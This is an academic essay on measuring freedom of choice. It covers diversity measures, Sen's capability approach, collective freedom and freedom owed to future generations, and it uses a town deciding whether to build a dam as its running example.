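Restricted independence, the tie between single options and the use of the nearest distance cannot all hold, even if the ranking is incomplete or intransitive. This contradiction depends on having at least four evenly spaced options, so it need not arise for every set of four. Using the furthest option instead of the nearest leads to the same contradiction. A mixture of the two also leads to a contradiction, given five evenly spaced options and a somewhat stronger axiom.

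Adding up the distances to every option on the menu avoids these contradictions, but it overvalues near-copies. If a menu has holidays of one and five weeks, a three-week holiday is 14 days from each, or 28 in all. A six-day holiday is almost the same as the one-week holiday, but it would add more freedom because its distances are 1 day and 29 days, or 30 in all. Van Hees therefore considers a further axiom, under which an option very close to one already on the menu never adds more than an option well away from all of them. This axiom contradicts the principle that the more distant of two options always adds more, whether distance from the menu is the sum or the average of the distances to its options.

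The problem seems to come from using one number to describe how a new option relates to a whole menu. Adding a two-week holiday to {1, 3} fills a gap between a shorter holiday and a longer one, while adding it to {3, 4} provides the first holiday of two weeks or less. In both cases, the nearest existing option differs by one week. An attribute measure can distinguish the two cases because {1, 3} already has the attribute "two weeks or less", which {3, 4} lacks. Weitzman's measure also avoids the contradiction. Bossert and colleagues derive it from a weaker independence axiom, which applies only when the new option is the first that their procedure would remove from each of the enlarged menus.

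### Compromise and substitution

Gustafsson measures a menu's freedom by its *expected compromise*, without calculating how much each new option adds. If someone wants an option drawn at random from everything possible and has to settle for the most similar one on the menu, the expected compromise is the expected difference between the two. The smaller it is, the more freedom the menu offers. For example, if someone is equally likely to want a holiday of one, two, three or four weeks, {1, 3} has an expected compromise of half a week and {3, 4} has one of three-quarters of a week. {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} tie at a quarter of a week, as their symmetry suggests they should.

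The idea suits the option standard well, because it measures how far people would have to depart from what they turn out to want. It also counts moderate options in a menu's favour, which a range does not. But it no longer treats all single options as equal, since a two-week holiday alone has an expected compromise of one week, while a one-week holiday alone has an expected compromise of a week and a half. More seriously, the result depends on how one lists the possible options, so the problem of grain now arises for that list instead of for the menu. If the list contained ten versions of the four-week holiday, each as likely as any other entry, {3, 4} would have a much smaller expected compromise than {1, 3}.

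Cote uses a similar idea of substitution but keeps the tie. Each option has a position in a space of possible options, with a bell curve centred on it that shows how good a substitute it is for anything nearby. At every point one takes the highest curve, and the menu's score is the total area beneath:

*D*(*A*) = ∫ max { exp(−‖*x* − *a*‖²) : *a* in *A* } d*x*.

The score rises as options spread out, and a near-copy of an existing option adds almost nothing. For options on a line, where a single option scores 1, two options score 1.11 when they are 0.2 apart, 1.52 when they are 1 apart and 1.97 when they are 3 apart. Cote shows that every new option raises the score and that the score depends only on the options' positions relative to one another.

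But the result depends on the unit of distance. Three options spaced 0.2 apart score 1.22, while two options 3 apart score 1.97. If we express every distance in units a tenth as large, the three options score higher, at 2.69 to 2.00. Someone therefore has to decide how different two options must be before one stops being a good substitute for the other.

Cote also develops measures of how *robustly* an option is available, meaning how much about the world would have to change before it disappeared. Philosophers in the republican tradition care about this because a person who can act only while somebody more powerful allows it does not seem free. Diversity measures don't capture this. If grazing is the only outdoor work left in the valley, an attribute measure gives outdoor work the same full weight as when three livelihoods provided it, even though a single landowner could now end it by fencing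 off the hills. The shifts at the cannery are similarly vulnerable because they all depend on one employer.

### Who chooses the attributes and weights

Every diversity measure needs some prior judgement of which differences matter. Weitzman, in *What to preserve*, says that the problem of preserving diversity is "ill defined so long as a value-of-diversity function is not specified". Bossert and colleagues say that similarity is plausibly a matter of "objective judgment or social norms", but these two sources may disagree. Even in a narrow field there may be several reasonable choices. For example, Ammann and Puppe (2025), in *Preference diversity*, apply the attribute approach to the preferences of a group of decision makers and offer a range of models.

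The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. With a weight of 3 for vehicle types and 1 for colours, {red car, red train} scores 7 and {red car, blue car} scores 5. If we swap the weights, the scores also swap. Garnett and Carter conclude that any judgement of dissimilarity depends on a view about which differences matter. Cote disagrees, because one could define the dissimilarity of two options as the chance that a person would not be indifferent between them, which is a fact about people. This definition makes the distances descriptive, but someone still has to choose which people to consider. Farmers may care a great deal about whether they grow barley or keep cows, while cannery workers may not. And if people have adapted to the loss of the river, they may report seeing little difference between fishing and grazing.

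People do not always need to agree on exact weights. If everyone gives vehicle type more weight than colour, they will all rank {red car, red train} above {red car, blue car}. If they agree only that no weight is negative, they can be sure that one menu is at least as diverse as another only when it has every attribute that the other has. This test applies inclusion to attributes instead of options, and it ranks more pairs of menus than ordinary inclusion does, because a menu can lose an option and keep all its attributes. But people have to start from the same list of attributes, and a town cannot list a feature of its river that nobody has yet learned to value.

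## Sen's capability approach

Sen decides which differences between options matter by describing the options as lives. On this view, a cannery job matters for what a person who takes it can do and be, and two shifts are different options only if they lead to different lives. Sen introduced this *capability approach* in a 1979 lecture, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*. The United Nations Development Programme has since used it widely as an alternative to judging countries by national income.

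### From resources to lives

A *functioning* is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished, getting about or taking part in public life. Cycling is a functioning, unlike owning a bicycle. The economist Leßmann explains that the functionings a person can achieve depend on her budget set, which contains the bundles of goods she can afford, and on a set of *conversion functions*, which are the ways she can use those goods. If she uses bundle *x* in way *f*, she gets the combination of functionings *f*(*x*). Her *capability set* contains every combination she could reach in this way.

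Suppose the power company pays every household in the flooded valley the same compensation, enough for a bicycle or a year's bus fares. One woman can cycle and lives beside the bus stop, so she has two ways of reaching a college in the next town. Her neighbour has a disability that prevents him from cycling, and no bus goes up his track. They have the same budget set, but only she can study at the college. Sen gives a similar example of two people with identical bicycles, one of whom is disabled. He adds that the disabled person may have come to terms with his situation, in which case a measure of happiness would not show his loss either.

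The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* sorts the conditions that affect conversion into personal, sociopolitical and environmental. Someone with a high metabolic rate needs more food to be equally well nourished, and someone in a cold place needs more fuel to keep warm. Adam Smith noticed that the clothes people need to appear in public without shame vary with the customs of their society, so a person who is poor only compared with her neighbours may lack this capability altogether.

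Public services can matter more than income for how long people live. In England and Wales, life expectancy rose by at least six and a half years in each of the decades 1911–21 and 1941–51, but by at most about four years in any other decade between 1901 and 1960. Sen attributes the difference to the planned distribution of food and medical care during the two world wars.

Each member of a capability set is a whole combination of functionings that a person could achieve together. A woman who could either teach or look after her father, but not both, has two possible lives. A checklist that recorded each capability separately would include both without showing that she has to choose between them. In his later writings, Sen often refers to "capabilities" in the plural, one for each aspect of life. This makes them easier to study but leaves out which ones people can have together.

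### Fasting and starving

The standard argument for looking at the opportunity set as well as the outcome compares fasting with starving. Two people may be equally undernourished, although one is fasting for religious reasons in a house full of food and the other has nothing to eat. A relief agency that looked only at body weight would treat them alike.

A census of occupations could count two shepherds in a valley without recording that one had turned down a teaching post and the other had no other work open to him.

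Sen's fasting example depends on which functionings are listed. If nourishment is the only one, fasting is just a worse alternative to eating, and being able to fast adds nothing of value. The option to fast has value of its own only if the list also includes religious observance.

### Real access and fair process

If options are lives that people have reason to value, freedom can increase without the number of options increasing. Sen argues that eradicating malaria from a region increases its residents' capability, even though it removes the "option" of living with malaria there, because the lives open to them are better.

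Formal permission is not enough for freedom either. Sen describes a man who is hungry because he is unemployed or badly paid, although nobody has stopped him from looking for better work. His *negative* freedom, the absence of interference by others, may be intact, but he lacks the *positive* freedom to avoid hunger. Sen argues that the same is true of famines. Many major modern famines happened when food was relatively plentiful and the law protected everyone's property, but groups such as landless labourers and fishermen could no longer obtain food legally. Steiner's ratio of open to blocked actions would show no loss of freedom here, because an action counts as blocked only if somebody prevents it. The economist Frank Knight preferred to say that such people lack "power" rather than freedom. Sen thinks the choice of word may not matter, provided that what these people lack gets the weight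 it deserves.

Capability sets describe the opportunity aspect of freedom, and Sen treats the process aspect separately. Foster imagines that Jill, the graduate who wanted to be a civil engineer, becomes a teacher instead. Society might have barred her from engineering as unsuitable for a woman, a local chieftain might have pressed her to adopt his preferences, or an official might have made the choice for her. Her opportunity set shows the first interference but not the second, because engineering remains open to her even though she no longer wants it. In the third case, the same jobs may be available, but the official chooses among them.

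A concern for process can also limit what people should do to equalise capabilities. Women tend to live longer than men, largely for biological reasons, so a government that cared only about giving everyone an equal capability for long life would favour men in health care. Sen objects that this would be unfair to women.

This separation is awkward for the option standard. Two towns could have identical capability sets after a dam is built, even if one voted for it and the other had it forced on them. Under the standard, both changes would be equally correctable. That seems right if both towns can now decide what to do next, but the second town has reason to doubt that it can. The philosopher John Alexander, who takes the republican view of freedom, would make the measure account for this doubt. On his account, a disabled person who can go out only because friends agree to help does not fully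 have the capability.

### Which capabilities count

The capability approach requires a judgment about which lives people have reason to value. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposes a list of ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; emotional attachment; practical reason; affiliation with others; relations with other species; play; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; and control over one's political and material environment. In her view, human dignity requires governments to secure a threshold level of each for everyone, and more of one does not make up for a shortfall in another. People remain free not to use a capability, for instance by fasting.

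Thresholds would define "sufficiently rich" in the option standard. A dam would fail the test if it left anyone below any of the ten thresholds, however many jobs it created. But losses above the thresholds would not count, so a dam that cut the town's good livelihoods from eight to three might still pass.

Sen refuses to fix a list of capabilities, because he thinks it would leave too little room for democracy and for values that people may come to hold. He wants the people concerned to choose the capabilities by public reasoning and democratic decision. They need not agree completely. Suppose four people think a unit of literacy is worth a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth as much as a unit of health. All four will prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health. But the first would choose three units of literacy over one of health, while the last would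 choose the unit of health.

Liberal critics object that either method imposes contested values. The philosopher John Rawls held that justice should be neutral between ideas of the good life, and should therefore concern the fair distribution of general-purpose means such as income and basic liberties. Sen replies that equal means don't have neutral effects, because people differ in what they can do with them. Sen is right about this, as the example of the villager whom no bus can reach shows. But his reply doesn't show that a judgement about which lives are valuable could be neutral, so the critics' objection still has some force.

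The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Susan Moller Okin found it suspicious that Nussbaum's list had hardly changed after years of cross-cultural discussion, and that Frances Stewart thought it reflected the values of a typical American liberal. Nussbaum answers that her list is a proposal for people to debate and adopt democratically, which brings her closer to Sen. She criticises Sen for refusing to commit himself, arguing that a just society has to limit some freedoms, such as the freedom to express racist views, and so must say which freedoms are important and which are bad.

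Whether the list of capabilities should be fixed matters for a town that wants to be able to correct its mistakes. Sen's method lets people add a capability when they learn to value it, but a company that dominates public debate could also get one removed. A fixed list is harder to manipulate but more likely to leave something out, especially if outsiders write it. When Sabina Alkire, a development researcher, used a participatory method to assess projects in Pakistan, she found that even very poor people valued religion and social participation as well as material well-being. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns suggests drawing up an ideal list before a practical one that allows for limited data, which would at least give the town a record of what its measurements omit.

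### Scoring a capability set

Foster offers the framework of several possible preferences as a theoretical basis for measuring capabilities, with each option a combination of functionings. Foster also suggests a middle course between effective freedom and Arrow's method, which needs exact probabilities. A comparison is accepted only if it holds for every probability in some range. For the young woman unsure of her tastes, farming is worth 10 if she loves outdoor work and nothing if she doesn't, while grazing is worth 6 either way. Farming is therefore the better single option only if the chance that she loves outdoor work is above 60%. People who put that chance between 20% and 50% can agree on grazing, much as Sen's four people can agree about health and literacy.

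In November 2025, Fayard and colleagues proposed a measure that scores diversity and value together. It has four parts:

- A life is a list of scores, one for each functioning, with higher scores always better.
- The *dominated region* *A*ᴰ of a capability set *A* contains every list of scores that some life in *A* equals or beats on every functioning.
- A function *v* gives the value that the person attaches to each life. It rises whenever one functioning improves and none gets worse.
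- A *freedom-sensitivity function* φ, which is positive except perhaps at zero, sets how much weight to give to lives of each value.

The score of the set is the total weight over the whole dominated region:

Φ(*A*) = ∫ φ(*v*(*a*)) d*a*, over all *a* in *A*ᴰ.

With two functionings, the dominated region of a finite set is the area under a staircase. A life nearly identical to one already in the set adds little or nothing to this area, while a good life of a different kind adds much more. Dominated lives add nothing, so an infinite set scores the same as three of its lives if each of the others is dominated by one of those three. Fayard and colleagues reason that, if the list of functionings is complete, a rational person would always choose one of the three anyway.

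They prove that the measure satisfies *strong monotonicity*. If *A*'s region contains all of *B*'s, plus a block outside *B*'s with some width in every dimension, then *A* scores strictly higher. This follows because the extra block has a positive volume and φ gives it a positive weight. Earlier measures by Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu lack this property because they score a set by the distance from a reference point, such as a poverty line, to the edge of its region, so adding a valuable life may leave the score unchanged. The new measure has a smaller problem of the same kind. If the only life in a set scores 1 on both functionings, adding one that scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second doesn't change the set's score, because it adds only a line, which has no area.

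Fayard and colleagues illustrate the measure with three sets of lives. Each life has two scores, and its value is their sum. *A* contains one life, (10, 3). *B* contains eight lives that differ by small steps, from (1, 8) and (2, 7) to (8, 1). *C* contains two contrasting lives, (2, 10) and (5, 5).

| Weight φ for a life of value *v* | *A* | *B* | *C* | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √*v* | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | *B* |
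| *v* | 195 | 204 | 210 | *C* |
| *v*² | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 | *A* |

Each set ranks first under one of the weightings. Squaring the values favours the set with the best single life, and taking square roots favours the one with the widest spread. Fayard and colleagues intend this, because they want φ to express how much a person cares about having a range of choices. But they leave how to find out a person's φ to future work. In the meantime, a company and a town that agreed on the value of every possible life in the valley could choose different weightings and reach opposite conclusions about the dam.

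The scores also depend on the scales used for the functionings, and self-respect, unlike distance, has no natural scale. Changing from kilometres to miles doesn't change the ranking, but other changes can. If we squared each score for the first functioning and left the value of every life unchanged, the figures in the middle row would become 2,450 for *A*, 1,302 for *B* and 906 for *C*, which reverses the ranking.

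### Inferring what people could have done

Calculating any of these scores requires knowing what is in the capability set. Silva-Leander (2011), in *On the Possibility of Measuring Freedom*, says that more than three decades after Sen first set out the approach, "practitioners have yet to measure a capability set". Researchers can observe what people do, but not what they could have done instead. Even the United Nations' Human Development Index, the best-known application of the approach, combines achievements and means (longevity, schooling and national income) rather than measuring capability sets. Sen thought the index crude but accepted it because his colleague Mahbub ul Haq persuaded him that only a single number could compete with national income for attention.

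Achievements are good evidence of opportunities that almost everyone takes, such as the chance to live longer. In 1984, South Africa had about seven times the income per head of China or Sri Lanka, but its life expectancy was 54 years, compared with 69 in China and 70 in Sri Lanka. Sen takes these life expectancies as a sign of how free people were to avoid an early death. The inference would not work for fasting or for a particular livelihood, because people often turn down those opportunities.

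Other researchers, including Jaya Krishnakumar and Tania Burchardt, have tried to go beyond achievements and estimate capabilities. This means inferring unseen opportunities from people's resources, choices and functionings, which requires an assumption about how likely people are to use an opportunity they have. If a tenth of the villagers teach, perhaps only a tenth could, or perhaps all of them could and most did not want to. Silva-Leander objects that such assumptions treat behaviour as constant and predictable, which Sen denies. For example, nobody could predict a religious fast from how much food a household has. This objection may be too demanding, since the models need only predict what share of a group will take up an option. Silva-Leander also quotes Sugden's harder objection that people invent new and meaningful things to do, which no observer can list in advance.

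Some researchers conclude that they must settle for measuring achievements. Alkire replies that measuring only achievements leaves out people's agency and opportunities, and it would again fail to distinguish a person who fasts from one who starves.

Silva-Leander proposes instead to measure freedom as Immanuel Kant understood it, as the ability to set valuable goals and act on them, even when this means giving up options, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. An observer would ask whether people had achieved something valuable and had intended to. People's motives are hidden, sometimes even from themselves, so Silva-Leander would apply the test to collective decisions, where observers can check things like turnout and lobbying. A town could use these checks to judge how it had decided to build a dam. But a fair vote for the dam would pass the test even if it left the townspeople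 with almost no options, and people who vote freely can still make mistakes that they later want to correct.

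## Whose options count when many people choose

The measures described so far apply to one person who can pick any option from a menu. Humanity has no such menu, because what one person can bring about depends on what others do, and humanity rarely chooses as a single agent. When a town votes for a dam, for example, the town makes a choice that no single resident makes.

*Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, credits the economist Basu with pointing out that even a consumer's budget set can depend on what she chooses. In a market with only two traders, if one of them asks for a different bundle that she can afford at the going prices, the prices may change and she may no longer be able to afford it. The problem disappears when there are so many traders that none of them can affect prices alone.

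### Cohen's locked room

The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with one key. Anyone may use the key to leave, but the door lets only one person out before locking for good. Nobody leaves, so each of the ten is still free to go, even though they could not all go. Cohen thought workers under capitalism were in a similar position, because any one of them might be able to rise out of the working class, but they could not all do so.

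In Cohen's room, each of the ten people has two options, staying and leaving, which makes 20 in total. But at most one person can leave, so there are only 11 possible results. If the door stayed open after someone left, the total would still be 20, but any combination of people could leave, which makes 1,024 possible results. Adding up individual options therefore overstates what the ten people in Cohen's room can have together. The same can happen after a dam floods a valley, where each farmer may be able to take the one vacant teaching post, but only one of them can have it.

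Schmidt (2020), in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, uses the two rooms to test the view that a society's freedom is just the aggregate of its members' freedom. Schmidt keeps this view, partly because anyone who also counts the unfreedom of groups must say which groups matter, and each person belongs to a great many, including the group of people who share their surname. The alternative to counting group unfreedom is to change the account of individual freedom.

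One way to do this is to count only *compossible* freedoms, those that one person can use without taking them away from others. Nobody in Cohen's room is then free to leave. The philosopher John Gray objected that a telephone network cannot carry everyone's calls at once either, yet we don't usually conclude that it makes its subscribers unfree. Kramer answers that the prisoners in Cohen's room lack a valuable freedom that those in the second room have, the freedom to leave without trapping anyone. Schmidt replies that this covers only what I might do to the others, not what they might do to me.

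Schmidt's own answer is the republican one, that I am less free if other people have a power over my options that I do not control. Any prisoner can lock the other nine in for life, and their only defence is to do the same first. No single telephone subscriber has a comparable power. This answer distinguishes the two cases well, but it does not cover losses that many people each cause a small part of. If a thousand anglers may each catch as many salmon as they like, they can together end the fishing, though none of them could do so alone.

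Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy model such conflicts by limiting how many people can have a given option on their menus at the same time. In Cohen's room, only one menu could include leaving. They assume that the same ranking of menus by freedom applies to everyone, that a menu offers more freedom than any smaller part of it, and that reallocating options among people cannot give everyone more freedom. According to *Ranking Sets of Objects*, it follows that a menu's freedom must be the sum of weights assigned to its options, the kind of measure that fails the test of the two cars. Such sums satisfy the last assumption because a reallocation leaves the total weight across all menus unchanged, so it cannot raise everyone's sum.

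### Options that depend on what others do

A *game form* describes what each person can do and which outcome follows from each combination of acts. Unlike a game, it leaves out people's preferences. For Cohen's room, it would list ten people, two acts for each, and a rule for who gets the key if several reach for it.

Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, argues that economists should compare game forms instead of opportunity sets when people affect one another. Suppose a man walks in a forest every weekend until a new law lets his neighbours hunt there. He may now stay at home for fear of being shot, although nobody has taken away any of his options. Other people's new options can also help. If a country lifts a ban on modern medicine, patients benefit from the option doctors gain.

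Bervoets derives two rules for ranking game forms for one person with known preferences. The *Max* rule ranks game forms by the best outcome she could reach if everyone else acted as she would like. The *MaxMin* rule ranks them by the best outcome she can guarantee herself, found by taking the worst outcome that could follow from each of her acts and choosing the best of these.

In Bervoets's example, a considerate non-smoker likes a restaurant best when another diner smokes a little and enjoys it. She likes a smoke-free restaurant slightly less, and dislikes one where the other diner fills the room with smoke. Max favours the restaurant that allows smoking, and MaxMin favours the one that bans it. Giving other people more options never reduces her freedom under Max and never increases it under MaxMin. Bervoets admits that both rules are too extreme, since other people can use freedom of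 speech either to share ideas or to slander. Both rules reduce to indirect utility when there is only one person.

For a prisoner who cares only about getting out, Max scores the two locked rooms equally, because she leaves in the best outcome of each. MaxMin ranks the second room higher, because there she can get out whatever the others do. This ranking seems right, but MaxMin would also score a telephone as worthless, because everyone might call at once. To avoid that, a measure needs some information about how people are likely to behave.

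Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, uses a person's *equilibrium menu*, which contains the outcomes she can achieve given how everyone else behaves. In Sher's example, a shared bicycle that is out a third of the time gives her a two-thirds chance of reaching any place she might want to visit. Two people might want the bicycle at the same time only a sixth of the time, but it is out a third of the time because people keep it in their rooms in case they need it later. How much freedom the bicycle gives people therefore depends partly on what they expect of one another.

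This method gives a sensible result for the telephone, but not for Cohen's room. Nobody there leaves, so each prisoner's equilibrium menu includes leaving, just as in the second room. *Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel 2021) has a similar difficulty. Its measure uses how often people choose each strategy to calculate how strongly their own strategies determine their outcomes, then adds up the results across people. It is meant for cases like the buses of 1950s Montgomery, where black passengers could legally keep their seats but risked arrest and losing their jobs if they did. But if it is certain that nobody will leave, every prisoner scores zero in both rooms. Both methods depend on present behaviour, so they can miss how easily one person could change everyone else's options.

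### Menus under a mechanism

In *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms*, the economists Christian Basteck and Ulysse Lojkine study *strategy-proof* mechanisms, under which nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. A person's menu contains the outcomes she could get by changing her own report while everyone else's stayed the same. Suppose the ten prisoners agree on an order, and only the first in that order who wants to leave does so. If nobody wants to leave, each prisoner has two options, for a total of 20. If everyone wants to leave, their wishes conflict, and the total falls to 11 because the first prisoner has two options and the others have one each.

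Basteck and Lojkine count two outcomes as different only if the chooser could have a preference between them. A red car and a blue car count as one outcome if she could never care about the colour of her car, but as two if she might care even slightly, so this only partly solves the problem of the two cars.

In their main result, Basteck and Lojkine prove that one mechanism *Pareto-dominates* another exactly when it gives everyone at least as much freedom and somebody strictly more. A mechanism Pareto-dominates another if it never makes anyone worse off and sometimes makes somebody better off. It gives a person at least as much freedom if, whatever other people report, her menu includes every option she would have under the other mechanism.

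The proof uses the fact that a strategy-proof mechanism always gives a person the best outcome on her menu. A new menu that contains everything on her old one therefore cannot make her worse off. Conversely, if the new menu lacks an outcome that was on the old one, the new mechanism makes her worse off whenever that outcome is her favourite, because the old mechanism would have given it to her.

This second half assumes that any outcome could be a person's favourite. Suppose the old mechanism always sends a woman to work in a lethal mine, and the new one lets her choose between farming and teaching. If nobody could like the mine best, the new mechanism is better for her whatever her tastes. But it does not give her more freedom in this sense, because the mine is not on her new menu. The result also leaves open whose options should count. A dictatorship maximises freedom by this definition,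 since nobody else can gain any without the dictator losing some.

Basteck and Lojkine similarly measure power over others by the outcomes that one person's report can bring about for them. In their example, three people take turns choosing from three objects. The first person has three options, the second two and the third one, and the first person's choice also affects what is left for the other two. They consider rules that assign one object to each person, are efficient, and that neither individuals nor groups can manipulate. With four or more people, no such rule can both give everyone a completely free choice in at least some circumstances and keep each person's power over any other to a minimum.

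Adding up individual menus can also understate what people can do together. In a yes-or-no vote, a person has both outcomes on her menu only if her vote is decisive. If a town votes by 900 to 100 to keep its dam, nobody's vote is decisive, so every menu contains a single outcome, just as if a governor had imposed the dam. Yet the townspeople together could vote to remove it. Theorists of rights describe such powers with effectivity functions, which specify how far each person or group can narrow down the final outcome. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting* (2009), Bervoets knew of no method for comparing game forms on this basis. This gap matters for the option standard because a majority's power to reverse a decision may do more to keep a mistake correctable than anything on an individual's menu.

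### Options that destroy other people's options

When one person uses an option, it can remove options from others. Sher quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's observation that a legislator can protect you from a neighbour who would tie you to a tree only by taking away some of the neighbour's liberty. Bervoets mentions a driver whose accident leaves another person unable to get around, and notes that a fixed list of acts for each person cannot represent this kind of loss. The extreme case is a widely held power to cause mass harm, such as having instructions for making a deadly pathogen at home. This power gives each person an extra option, but any one person who uses it could remove most of everybody's options.

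Suppose ten people live below a dam and each can choose from six livelihoods. Blasting charges would add quarrying, tunnelling and well-digging. But anyone with charges could also breach the dam, which would leave all ten with two livelihoods to choose from. The town can ban charges, sell them freely, or license two people to use them under supervision that makes a breach impossible.

| Policy | Livelihoods per person | Total | Minimum | Largest gap |
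|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 6 | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| Two licences | 9 for two people, 6 for eight | 66 | 6 | 3 |
| Free sale, no breach | 9 | 90 | 9 | 0 |
| Free sale, after a breach | 2 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

If the town counts what people can do as long as nobody breaches the dam, free sale has the highest total and the highest minimum, and no inequality. If it counts only what people can rely on whatever their neighbours do, free sale has the lowest total and the lowest minimum. Licences then have the highest total, and their minimum is the same as a ban's. The gap is smaller under a ban than under licences, but it is just as small in the flooded town, where everyone is equally badly off.

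*Ranking Sets of Objects* describes how Kranich derived the difference between two people's numbers of options as a measure of inequality. One of Kranich's axioms says that adding the same new options to both menus does not change how equal they are, which is why the flood does not affect the measure. Such a measure needs to be combined with some concern for how much people have. Schmidt mentions *prioritarian* weightings, which give more weight to people with less freedom. If we add up the square roots of the ten people's counts, for example, licences score 25.6, a ban 24.5 and the flooded town 14.1. Licences score higher than the ban because two people have more options and nobody has fewer.

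The town could also consider how likely a breach is. Suppose each person with charges has a 1% chance of breaching the dam, independently of the others. With ten people, the chance of a breach is just under 10%, and free sale gives each person an expected 8.3 livelihoods, well above the six under a ban. With 100 people, the chance is 63% and the expected number falls to 4.6. Free sale becomes worse than a ban once the town has more than 55 people, even though each person's chance of breaching the dam is still 1%.

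The guaranteed minimum would be two livelihoods even if only a few people had unsupervised charges and were very unlikely to misuse them. Relying on that minimum seems too strict, since it would also rule out many ordinary risks. But the expected number may be too lenient, because enough extra livelihoods could outweigh the loss from a breach. The town can lift a ban that turns out to be a mistake, but it may find out that free sale was a mistake only when somebody breaches the dam, and banning charges then will not bring back the lost livelihoods.

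## Leaving options to later generations

When a town decides to build a dam, most of the people who will live beside it do not yet exist, so they cannot vote or say what they want. Resource economists have traditionally held that the living owe future generations a certain level of welfare. From the early 1980s, several economists and philosophers argued that the living owe them opportunities instead, and Weikard used freedom rankings to work out what that might mean.

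### A guest in a borrowed house

The economist Page (1982), in *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity*, argues that it makes little sense to hold the living responsible for whether their descendants are happy or hard-working, because they cannot control that. They can decide whether to leave behind clean water, good soil and sources of energy. In *Intergenerational justice in energy policy*, a chapter in the same book, the political philosopher Brian Barry similarly argues that the living are not responsible for how much satisfaction later people get from their opportunities. Control over opportunities also fades with time, since the next generation may squander what it inherits. Page replies that the living can at least avoid making it certain that distant generations will lack them.

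This explains why the living do not owe later generations welfare, but not why they owe them anything. Page bases the obligation on John Locke's idea that people justly acquire what they produce by their own work. Byron therefore had a right to burn his own books, but nobody alive wrote Shakespeare's plays or produced the oil in the ground. The living hold these things only because time has passed, so they have no right to destroy them or use them up.

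Page compares the living to someone who borrows a friend's house for a month. Before leaving, a considerate guest restocks the refrigerator and mows the lawn. Leaving money instead would give the friend more choice, but Page thinks the guest's duty is to restore particular things, and that flowers would be a gift beyond that duty.

For a theory of opportunity, this is surprisingly close to a coarse-grained version of the restoration standard. Just as the guest may replace the rice with something similar, a generation may exhaust one metal if others can serve the same purposes. Page suggests keeping the cost of extracting resources roughly constant in each major sector, such as energy. He also limits the duty to "essential" opportunities, which people might trade in small amounts but not large ones. For example, someone wrongly jailed for a day could perhaps name a sum that would make up for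 it, but there may be no such sum for twenty years in jail.

The main objection is that leaving money is more efficient. Suppose that spending $100,000 on a nuclear plant would save four lives thirty years from now, while spending it on a short-term safety programme would save two lives, now or later. If people spend half the money on the programme now, they save one life. The other half, invested at 7%, grows to about $381,000 in thirty years, enough to save seven more. Both generations do better than if all the money had gone to the plant.

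Page answers that an investment can compensate later generations only if somebody makes it. When a dam floods farmland, the people who gain from it can compensate the farmers afterwards, but nobody can go back and make an investment that needed a century to grow. High returns also cannot last that long. At 10% a year, in an economy growing at 3%, a fund worth 0.14% of today's economy would be as large as the whole economy after a hundred years. These replies show that the possibility of compensating later people does not by itself excuse harming them, though they do not show that compensation is always wrong.

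### Weikard's case for equal freedom

Howarth (1997) argues in *Sustainability as Opportunity* that if people alive at the same time should have equal opportunities, then opportunities should not shrink from one generation to the next. He explains the connection in *Sustainability and the Fair-Sharing Principle*. Today's adults and children are contemporaries, so the adults may not use their greater power to narrow the children's opportunities. Those children will owe the same to their own children, and so on. The argument therefore extends to distant generations without assuming that anyone has direct duties to people who do not yet exist.

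Weikard agrees with Page about control but considers it a secondary reason for leaving options to later generations. He argues that even if we could predict and supply exactly what would satisfy our descendants, they should still be free to make their own choices. He would leave them options because we do not know what it will be possible to produce or what they will want, and because we should respect their autonomy.

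The first two grounds are instrumental. If a restaurant serves only one dish and may run out of it, a diner does better to choose another restaurant that serves two dishes she likes slightly less. Autonomy would matter even without uncertainty. Weikard imagines a student who thinks law would be a very interesting career but studies philosophy or mathematics instead, because she does not want all her important decisions to be behind her. On this view, we do not know what later people will want partly because they are free to decide it.

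Unlike the student, who keeps options open for herself, a generation that conserves a forest keeps them open for others. To extend the argument from her case to theirs, Weikard needs the further premise that it is wrong to be paternalistic towards later generations. Most people would probably accept that, but it doesn't settle how much the living should give up.

Weikard argues for equal freedom rather than the greatest total. Suppose each of two generations could have ten livelihoods, but by using up the river the first could have 16 and leave the second with six. The total would rise from 20 to 22, so maximising freedom would favour using up the river. Weikard objects that this lets some people's gains outweigh other people's losses, which is John Rawls's complaint against utilitarianism. Maximising could be just as hard on the living. If giving up one livelihood now added one for each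 of fifty later generations, the living would have to give it up, and perhaps most of the others too. Weikard asks only that later generations have at least as much freedom as we do.

Equal freedom between two generations is harder to define. The economist Julian Le Grand called a distribution equitable if it results from informed people choosing from equal sets of options. Weikard tests this definition on Max, who likes television, and Nancy, who likes her work. If Nancy could also become a teacher but doesn't want to, their sets are unequal, but the result may be fair. If the best television programmes disappear, their sets remain equal, but only Max is worse off. By the same reasoning, a generation that loved rivers could have as many options as its ancestors and still have a complaint if the rivers were gone.

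Weikard concludes that the value of a set of options depends on people's preferences. But he also says that we must not compare sets by preferences over the options that matter most for later choice, because autonomy requires leaving those choices open. He offers no measure that meets both demands. His proposal gives a good reason to apply freedom rankings to later generations, but a town could not use it to decide whether a particular dam leaves them enough options.

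Weikard's position on substitution is clear and falls between weak and strong sustainability. Under *weak sustainability*, each generation must be at least as well off as the one before, whatever it inherits. Under *strong sustainability*, people must preserve natural resources themselves, because other things cannot replace them. Weikard would let people use up a resource as long as essential choices remain. A town that replaced its river with a cannery and a school would pass the weak test if its people lived as well as before, but fail the strong one because the river was gone. Under Weikard's test, the result would depend on whether any of the lost livelihoods was essential, and to whom.

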